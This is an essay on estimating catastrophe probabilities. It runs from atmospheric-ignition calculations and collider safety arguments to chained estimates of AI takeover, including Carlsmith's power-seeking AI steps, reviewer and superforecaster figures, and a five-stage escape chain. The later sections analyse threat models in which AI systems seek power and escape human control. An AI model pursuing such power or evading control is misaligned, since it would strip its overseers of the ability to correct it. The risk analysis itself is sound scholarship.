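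By then bombs were getting much bigger. The largest, the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961, released 50 megatons, about 2,500 times as much energy as Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke write that larger bombs reduced the estimated safety margin and that fear of a chain reaction persisted throughout the testing programme. Larger bombs did reduce the margin that existed because bombs could not heat enough air, but they could not push the safety factor below its minimum of 1.6, because that figure was already calculated for the worst possible temperature.

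Wiescher and Langanke also identify a reaction missing from the original analysis. Some of the neutrons released by fission strike nitrogen-14 in the air and turn it into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had considered whether neutrons from nitrogen fusion could keep the burning going, but not this effect of the bomb's own neutrons. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The reaction posed no danger of ignition, because each one uses up a neutron and releases a proton, so the reactions cannot multiply. Overlooking a reaction had worse consequences in the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954.

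In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory revisited the problem with more detailed calculations. They covered burning in which the radiation is about as hot as the material around it or much cooler. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They also calculated that if the oceans contained 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, an explosion of 20 million megatons, equal to 400,000 Tsar Bombas, could ignite them.

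### What physicists knew before Trinity

LA-602 dates from August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test, so the decision to go ahead can't have depended on it. Some retellings get the order wrong, including *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, which has Teller and Konopinski announcing their findings six months before the test. Today I Found Out correctly puts the calculations before the test and the published summary after it.

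The calculations began in 1942. In a 1991 interview, transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that after Teller raised the idea in Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, "got quite excited" and went to see Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke write that the two men talked it over at Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan. According to Compton's memoir, they decided more experiments were necessary.

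Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He said this quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer when he returned. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on it in 1943.

Bethe told Horgan that by the time of the test he was completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He worried only that the initiator, which he had helped design, might fail and the bomb would fizzle. He was recalling events from more than 45 years earlier, and in the same interview he misdated a well-known remark of Compton's by over a decade. But he was just as confident in his *Bulletin* article, published eight months after Trinity, where he claimed that existing bombs were "safe by enormous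 margins". His argument there allowed for the strongest possible resonance, so if he already had it in 1945, the missing cross sections mattered less than Wiescher and Langanke suggest.

Other evidence suggests slightly more doubt. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make this contrast. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, recalled that when the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

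In the official *Manhattan District History*, Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961) credited "science and common sense" with assuring the impossibility of ignition. Their account is less useful on this point because they wrote it in 1946 and 1947, when the outcome of the test was already known.

### The odds attributed to Compton

The best-known figure for the risk comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck did for *The American Weekly* in 1959. Accounts of the interview disagree on the figure. Nautilus reports that Compton wanted the project to proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. In Horgan's version, he approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million, a ninth of the Nautilus figure.

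In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent uses the larger figure and doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced it. He found nothing in LA-602 that resembles an estimate of the risk or would allow anyone to derive one. The safety factor of 1.6 doesn't provide one, because it is a ratio between two rates of energy flow and can't be read as odds against ignition. Turning it into a probability would require some idea of how likely LA-602 was to contain an error large enough to reverse the result.

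Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, and Bethe replied through another physicist, Kurt Gottfried. Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He considered LA-602 definitive and said it made talk of probabilities meaningless, because no plausible event could create the conditions for ignition. His conclusion was stronger than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's own.

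Bethe had earlier blamed Buck. He wrote in the *Bulletin*, in reply to an article that revived the story in 1975, that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never seems to have corrected an account that had him gambling with humanity's future. Bethe and Kent could both be partly right. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's, so Compton may have believed in a risk that the physicists who worked on the problem had already dismissed.

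The smaller version of the figure has since entered the debate about AI. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) relays a news report in which the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to do what Compton had supposedly done. He and three of his MIT students proposed that the companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark himself calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. If Kent and Bethe are right about the original figure, there was no calculation behind it for the companies to imitate.

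## Hidden steps in impossibility arguments

An impossibility argument need only show that one necessary condition is missing, but showing this can take many steps, any of which might contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how much the chance of such a mistake should worry someone who reads that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Their test case was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth.

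Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and let A mean that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report gives a figure for P(X | A), because its authors can't allow for mistakes they don't know they have made. The reader wants to know P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The second product is the risk from argument failure, which occurs when the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate is wrong.

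Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader might think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first product is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, making P(X | A) zero, the reader's estimate would still be one in a million.

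Ord and colleagues' evidence for the chance of a flaw is a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error could be higher, though Ord and colleagues accept that physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers. They have no comparable evidence for P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which they admit is usually harder to estimate.

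### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth needs a theory of gravity. She applies it in a model, which specifies where the asteroid is, how fast it is moving and which other bodies matter. Then she calculates the asteroid's path. If T means that the theory is adequate for the purpose, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, then

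P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The last factor has no condition because an arithmetic error is assumed to be equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate. The argument is a conjunctive chain, so if each part has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole has about a 97 percent chance.

Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake could kill someone. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably more careful than hospital staff, but they consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess.

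Their example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers had treated lithium-7 as almost inert, but a fast enough neutron breaks its nucleus into helium and tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause another reaction. The extra tritium fused, and neutrons from that fusion split more of the bomb's uranium. Ord and colleagues call the lithium-7 reaction decay, which isn't quite right, because lithium-7 is stable. They are right that the designers had an adequate theory of nuclear reactions but left an important reaction out of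 their model.

Castle Bravo's yield was roughly two to four times what its designers expected. An error that large in the nitrogen cross section would have eliminated the 1.6 safety factor against igniting the atmosphere. However, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had deliberately chosen a high value for the cross section, whereas Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield.

As an example of a failure of theory, Ord and colleagues cite the physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's cooling that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. This was also an impossibility argument, since it implied that the Earth could not be as old as geologists thought. The Earth is in fact about 4.5 billion years old. Ord and colleagues attribute Kelvin's error to radioactive decay, which heats the Earth's interior and which nobody had discovered when he began his calculations.

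Kelvin's main mistake was to assume that heat could move through the Earth only by conduction. The missing heat source mattered less, because conduction is so slow that extra heat deep inside would hardly have reached the surface in 40 million years. In 1895, the year before radioactivity was discovered, his former assistant John Perry showed that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily through the deep interior, as it would if the material there could flow. So Kelvin's failure was largely one of modelling, and the physics of his time was enough to find it. His argument was also a calculation of heat gained and lost, like the one that ruled out igniting the atmosphere, so relying on the conservation of energy isn't enough to make such an argument safe.

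### The strangelet bound

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared the collider might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet might attract a nucleus, absorb it, and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

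According to Kent, five things would have to be true for this to happen:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Negatively charged strangelets can be stable, or nearly so.
3. RHIC can produce them.
4. They survive the collisions that slow them down.
5. They then absorb nuclei in a runaway reaction.

He writes that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. Any one of those arguments, if it were certain, would rule out the disaster.

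In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) wanted to bound the risk without relying on the theory of heavy-ion collisions. They found a possible loophole in the usual argument, which was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, whatever it produces flies off at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams would meet head-on and might leave a strangelet almost at rest.

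Dar and colleagues therefore considered collisions in space between two cosmic rays, a few of which are nearly head-on. They estimated how many cosmic rays are heavy nuclei and how often two of these nuclei collide nearly head-on. They argued that a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would survive, that thin interstellar gas would stop it in about five million years, and that it would end up in a newly forming star. It would then convert the star into strange matter, causing an explosion rather like a supernova. But astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets increased the number of explosions by half. On that assumption, the chance that a single RHIC collision produces a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions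 a year, so the annual risk must be below two in a billion.

By Ord and colleagues' count, this argument takes about 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error of modelling or calculation, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 percent. That is more than a million times the claimed limit on the annual risk.

This is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance that RHIC destroys the Earth. It may be too high, since Dar and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions throughout and some errors would be too small to use up the margin. The claimed limit adds up to two in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. If the estimate is right, argument failure adds less than that only if the chance of catastrophe when the argument fails is below about seven in a million. Someone might well believe the chance is that low because of the theoretical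 case against dangerous strangelets, but they would then be relying on the sort of theory that Dar and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

An impossibility argument can have a flaw that checking its arithmetic would not reveal. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that a strangelet might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. Such a strangelet could destroy the Earth if RHIC made it, but one made in space would decay before it reached a star, so astronomers would see no extra supernovae.

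Kent concludes that observations alone can't set a limit on the risk, because connecting them to the collider always takes some theory. He says a claimed limit therefore requires at least as much confidence in every assumption behind it. This is stricter than the formula requires, since a false assumption adds to the risk only if catastrophe might follow from it. But he is right that a limit of two in 100 million can't be accepted as stated if its assumptions are merely reasonable.

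Dar and colleagues also misinterpreted their own result. They wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their limit of two in a billion per year, multiplied by 500 million years, comes to 1, which is consistent with the Earth probably being destroyed by then. Kent stresses that the limit is only an upper bound, so the real risk could be far lower, or zero.

Brookhaven's reviewers, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, relied mainly on theory in the end. Kent reports that they at first offered the cosmic-ray evidence as sufficient reassurance by itself, but withdrew this claim after he criticised it. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they say well-established physical laws firmly exclude the proposed disasters.

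### What survival can prove

Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a flaw in arguments that treat the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Even if such catastrophes were common, every observer would be on a planet that had escaped so far, because nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

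For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom could avoid the bias by looking at other planets and stars. None of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, and astronomers see many stars more than 10 billion years old. The bound that Dar and colleagues derived from supernovae also concerns other stars, so this objection largely does not apply to it.

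Vacuum decay is harder to deal with. Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody would have any warning, because light from the destruction would arrive at the same moment as the bubble.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay often destroyed whole regions of space, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Using a model of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. They then assumed, from Brookhaven's report, that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as a collider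 would, which put the annual risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent replied to the first published version of Tegmark and Bostrom's correction. He argued that the rate of catastrophes usually can't be inferred from when the Earth formed. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so a planet that forms late has the same chance as an early one of lasting long enough for observers to evolve. The argument works only for catastrophes that would also have prevented the planet from forming, such as vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom's revised version thanks Kent for spotting loopholes and relies on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

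Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. He wrote that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, Brookhaven's analysis supports a factor of only 10, which would raise the limit to one in 10 billion. Ord and colleagues cite the selection effect as a flaw that experts had missed in an important safety argument. Kent's reply strengthens their case by showing that the calculation meant to repair the flaw also depended on doubtful steps.

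### Three arguments about black holes

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had to answer a similar fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which began operating in 2008. According to Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, their reasons for thinking it safe had changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 theorists showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost immediately through Hawking radiation, the particles that black holes are expected to emit, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned that theory.

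CERN then commissioned more work. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments and designed the later ones to hold even if the earlier ones failed.

They first argued that a black hole made in a collider would evaporate. In quantum mechanics, an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law would protect such a black hole. They estimated that it would last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, but several different derivations predict it.

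They then supposed that black holes don't evaporate. Cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years, and most would start with an electric charge. Matter slows charged particles, so the Earth would stop the lighter black holes and the Sun the heavier ones. If these black holes were dangerous, neither the Earth nor the Sun should still exist. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection applies to the survival of the Earth and the Sun, but many other stars have also lasted for billions of years.

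A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might be trapped. So black holes would be dangerous only if they lost their charge without evaporating. They could lose it if their electric fields created pairs of charged particles, but this process follows from quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation, which makes black holes evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which only one of these happens.

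Finally, they supposed that black holes are both stable and neutral. How fast one would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger short-range form to its familiar one. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the black hole would take longer to grow than the solar system has left. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars like the Sun, but astronomers know of some that are more than a billion years old. Every possible distance falls within at least one of these ranges.

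Ord and colleagues praise this arrangement. The safety case fails only if every layer fails, whereas one bad step can undermine the whole strangelet bound. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaporation argument has a one in 100 chance of failing, that the charge argument would fail in one in 10 of those cases, and that the argument from growth rates and white dwarfs would fail in one in 100 of the cases where both of the others fail. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

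The layers depend on one another, but some of that dependence strengthens the case. If quantum theory were wrong in a way that stopped black holes from evaporating, it would probably also stop them from losing their charge, and the Earth and stars would then provide good evidence of safety. Giddings and Mangano admit that they can't be sure of this. Black holes lose their charge through a process outside the horizon, the boundary from within which nothing can escape, but they evaporate through Hawking radiation, which involves the horizon itself, so a mistake about the horizon might affect only evaporation.

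The case is also weaker because the arguments from charge and from white dwarfs both depend on cosmic rays producing enough black holes, so a serious mistake about production could undermine both. Giddings and Mangano tried to limit this risk by making pessimistic assumptions about what cosmic rays are made of. They also used evidence from neutron stars, but acknowledged that it would be weaker if most of the highest-energy cosmic rays were heavy nuclei.

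The same two people also wrote all three arguments. Johnson points out that Mangano worked for CERN and that Giddings was expecting a visiting position there. All five members of the group that wrote CERN's official safety assessment came from its theory division. None of this shows that they made a mistake, but a shared desire to see the LHC run could have influenced all three arguments.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the official assessment, concluded that the stability of astronomical bodies shows that such collisions cannot be dangerous. Johnson describes how the wording became stronger as it passed through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The assessment said they presented no conceivable danger, and a CERN committee then called it "proof".

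Mangano once mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Johnson explains that this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. The figure depends on the model of black holes and white dwarfs being correct. Even a one in a billion chance that this model is wrong is vastly larger, so 10⁻⁴⁰ can't be used as the probability that the LHC is dangerous.

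Johnson suggests using the error rates in published papers instead, which would give the safety assessment a one in 10 or one in 100 chance of being flawed. These figures are too high to use directly. The one in 10 is the rate of flawed statistical results in two journals. The researchers who found these flaws attributed most of them to rounding and copying mistakes, few of which would overturn a paper's conclusion.

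The critics' calculations can fail too. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) described a black hole that would evaporate too slowly to be harmless and could emit dangerous radiation at up to 10¹⁶ watts. He said he disagreed with Giddings and Mangano only about their initial assumptions. In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied that his own formula gives about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less. They said he had used an equation relating a black hole's mass to its radius at a scale where it doesn't apply. This invalidates his radiation figure, but by Johnson's account they did not answer all of his arguments.

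Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied with the LHC's safety case. They imagined a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the probability of destroying the Earth would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

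Giddings and Mangano's paper contains part of that argument. Even if their safety case failed, the LHC could not make black holes unless extra dimensions existed and made gravity strong enough, which they say most physicists consider somewhat unlikely. Most of the black holes would also move fast enough to escape the Earth. A flaw in the safety case would therefore still leave several obstacles to a catastrophe, although these two points don't settle whether the risk is below 0.15 percent.

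All of these arguments cover only a limited range of collisions. When Dar and colleagues applied their strangelet bound to the LHC, where heavy nuclei would collide with about 30 times as much energy, the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 50,000. Sokolov and Pshirkov had to do a new analysis, *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016), for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. The nitrogen energy balance covered every temperature a bomb might produce, so it did not have this limitation.

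### Dropping a pencil

Any safety argument might be wrong, but Ord and colleagues argue that this is no reason to avoid all action. Nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The two tiny risks cancel out, so they give no reason to choose either action.

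This reply works for the pencil but not for the LHC. Published theories described how the collider might produce black holes, but no comparable theory described how leaving it switched off might do so. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief science officer, overlooked this difference when he compared the risk to the tiny quantum-mechanical chance of a pen falling through a table. Johnson objects that critics of the LHC had a specific mechanism in mind and weren't relying on the fact that quantum mechanics allows almost anything. The question was whether physicists could exclude that mechanism.

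The reply leaves people to judge which mechanisms are plausible enough to count, since the formula doesn't determine this. The reply also depends on there being no better reason to expect disaster from one choice than from the other, so it would not justify ignoring a risk that someone had good reason to take seriously.

Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept a report's risk estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10 percent chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

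### Doubt about arguments for doom

Allowing for argument failure raises a very low estimate of a catastrophe's probability, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues note that the effect is symmetrical, so a very high estimate falls. They discuss only low estimates because they are writing about claims of safety.

Suppose someone has an argument that gives a 99.5 percent probability of AI catastrophe if anybody builds superintelligence. They think it has a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and that the probability of catastrophe would be 25 percent if it were. Their overall estimate should be

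0.995 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 ≈ 0.92

That is still very high, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe has risen from one in 200 to about one in 12. To reach 99 percent overall, they would have to be about 99.3 percent sure the argument was sound.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Prakash Narayanan's estimate of zero. If there is a 1 percent chance that his economic argument is wrong, and a 1 percent chance of doom in that case, the risk is at least one in 10,000. To get to zero, he would have to be certain either that his argument is right or that doom wouldn't happen even if it were wrong.

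Doubt about an argument limits confidence in its conclusion, whether the argument is for catastrophe or against it, but not always by the same amount. If a physicist is 99 percent sure of an argument that a collider can't destroy the Earth, and would put the risk at one in 1,000 without it, her overall estimate of the risk is one in 100,000. This is much lower than her 1 percent doubt about the argument because a disaster would be unlikely even if the argument failed. Someone 99 percent sure of an argument for AI catastrophe could be equally confident in its conclusion only if they thought catastrophe was 99.9 percent likely without that argument.

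This supports the asymmetry thesis for events that already look improbable, perhaps because they need several unlikely things to happen together. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics partly about whether AI catastrophe is such an event, so the formula can't settle their dispute. The dispute depends on how probable catastrophe looks once someone lists its conditions and assigns each a probability.

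## AI catastrophe written as a chain of steps

The best-known chain with a probability for every step is by Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

His argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and it understands the world well enough to see what power would do for it. Power helps with almost any goal, so Carlsmith thinks a system like this would have a reason to seek it if its goals were wrong. His chain runs as follows:

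| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
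| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. Step 6 is therefore mostly a question about values. For anyone who counts permanent loss of control as an AI catastrophe, the chain ends at step 5, with a probability of 5.4 percent.

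Most of his doubt is about steps 3 and 5. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought developers might manage that by training hard against power-seeking and limiting what the system could do. On step 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control. Governments might respond to a disaster on that scale by recalling products or banning some systems.

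Carlsmith called his numbers unstable, and by May 2022, 13 months after publishing them, he had raised his total to more than 10 percent. The updated report gives no new figures for the steps. Raising only steps 3 and 5, from 40 to 57 percent each, would bring the total to 10.4 percent.

Small changes to every step add up quickly. If each of the six probabilities rises by ten percentage points (with step 6 stopping at 100), the product becomes

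0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 0.127

If each falls by ten points, it becomes

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 0.016

The total ranges from 1.6 to 12.7 percent, a factor of nearly eight, although few people could say whether their confidence in a claim like step 3 is 40 percent or 50. A ten-point change matters most in the least probable steps, because raising a step from 40 to 50 percent multiplies the total by 1.25, while raising one from 80 to 90 multiplies it by only 1.125. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the steps gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

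### What the reviewers made of the same steps

Open Philanthropy asked others to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. By 2023 it had published twelve reviews, and ten of the reviewers had put numbers on all or nearly all of his steps. The figures are percentages. The last column gives each reviewer's stated overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, which they did not have to calculate from the steps.

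| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
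| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 1.7 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Nate Soares used only three steps. He gave 85 percent to APS systems arriving by 2070, 95 percent to alignment being the much harder option, and 95 percent to catastrophe given those two. The product is 77 percent, and he put the overall risk higher. The twelfth reviewer, also anonymous, gave no figure for step 3 and put the overall risk below 0.001 percent.

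Thorstad's total is about one in five million, and Soares's is nearly four million times as high. Thorstad's is low mainly because he considered two necessary steps, 3 and 5, almost certainly false. Those two alone would bring the product down to five in a million even if he were sure of the other four. The number of steps therefore matters little, and his reasoning is closer to an impossibility bound. Garfinkel gave no step a probability below 15 percent, so his total of 0.4 percent depends on all six steps being needed.

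Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2 percent, but for very different reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070 but thought serious damage very likely if they were built and hard to align. The engineer was confident they would arrive but expected people to prevent serious damage.

Most of the stated totals closely match the products, probably because the reviewers got their totals by multiplying, so the match isn't an independent check on the method. Kokotajlo is the exception, with a stated total of 65 percent and a product of 44 percent. He and Soares both worried that multiplying many stages gives misleadingly low answers. His higher total could also include catastrophes that happen in some other way, in which case the two figures are consistent.

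### What the superforecasters made of them

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put Carlsmith's steps to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and made their last forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The group's medians for the six steps were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent, which multiply to

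0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percent. But when the superforecasters gave a probability for all six steps holding together, their median was 1 percent, five times as high.

This doesn't prove that any of them was inconsistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people judge a chain of two steps. The first gives 90 and 10 percent, the second gives 10 and 90, and the third gives 10 and 10. Their products are 9, 9 and 1 percent, so the median product is 9 percent. But the median for each step is 10 percent, and multiplying those medians gives 1 percent. Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether their products differed from the probability they would have given without the steps, which is a better test because it compares each person's two answers.

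The superforecasters nearly agreed with Carlsmith up to step 4. Their medians imply about a 10 percent chance that misaligned AI systems will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and his figures imply 13.5 percent. They disagreed more about whether such damage would grow into permanent loss of human power, to which Carlsmith gave a 40 percent chance and the superforecasters 5 percent. The superforecasters were also much less sure than he was that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that last question as largely one of ethics, and he sees less reason to defer to good forecasters on it.

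The superforecasters gave a higher figure when the question was worded differently. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, exists by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6 percent. They also gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070, so the probability of both is 0.4 × 0.06, or 2.4 percent. The 2.4 percent figure can't be compared directly with their 1 percent, because it covers another 130 years and doesn't require Carlsmith's six steps.

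Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response, mainly because the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much. He compared himself to the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament who still disagreed with superforecasters after arguing with them. A tournament participant commented under his post that there had been hardly any arguing, at least in their own group.

### Five chances to escape

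The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used a chain in 2025 to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares in a review of their book. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quoted the five stages in a reply and checked his understanding of them with the blogger. Each stage is a way for humanity to escape, with the probability that it works if the earlier ones have failed:

1. Nobody ever builds a superintelligence that could seize power (10 percent).
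2. Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align it (70 percent).
3. Researchers find better alignment methods, and companies use them (70 percent).
4. An AI tries something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut such systems down (60 percent).
5. The AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone (20 percent).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

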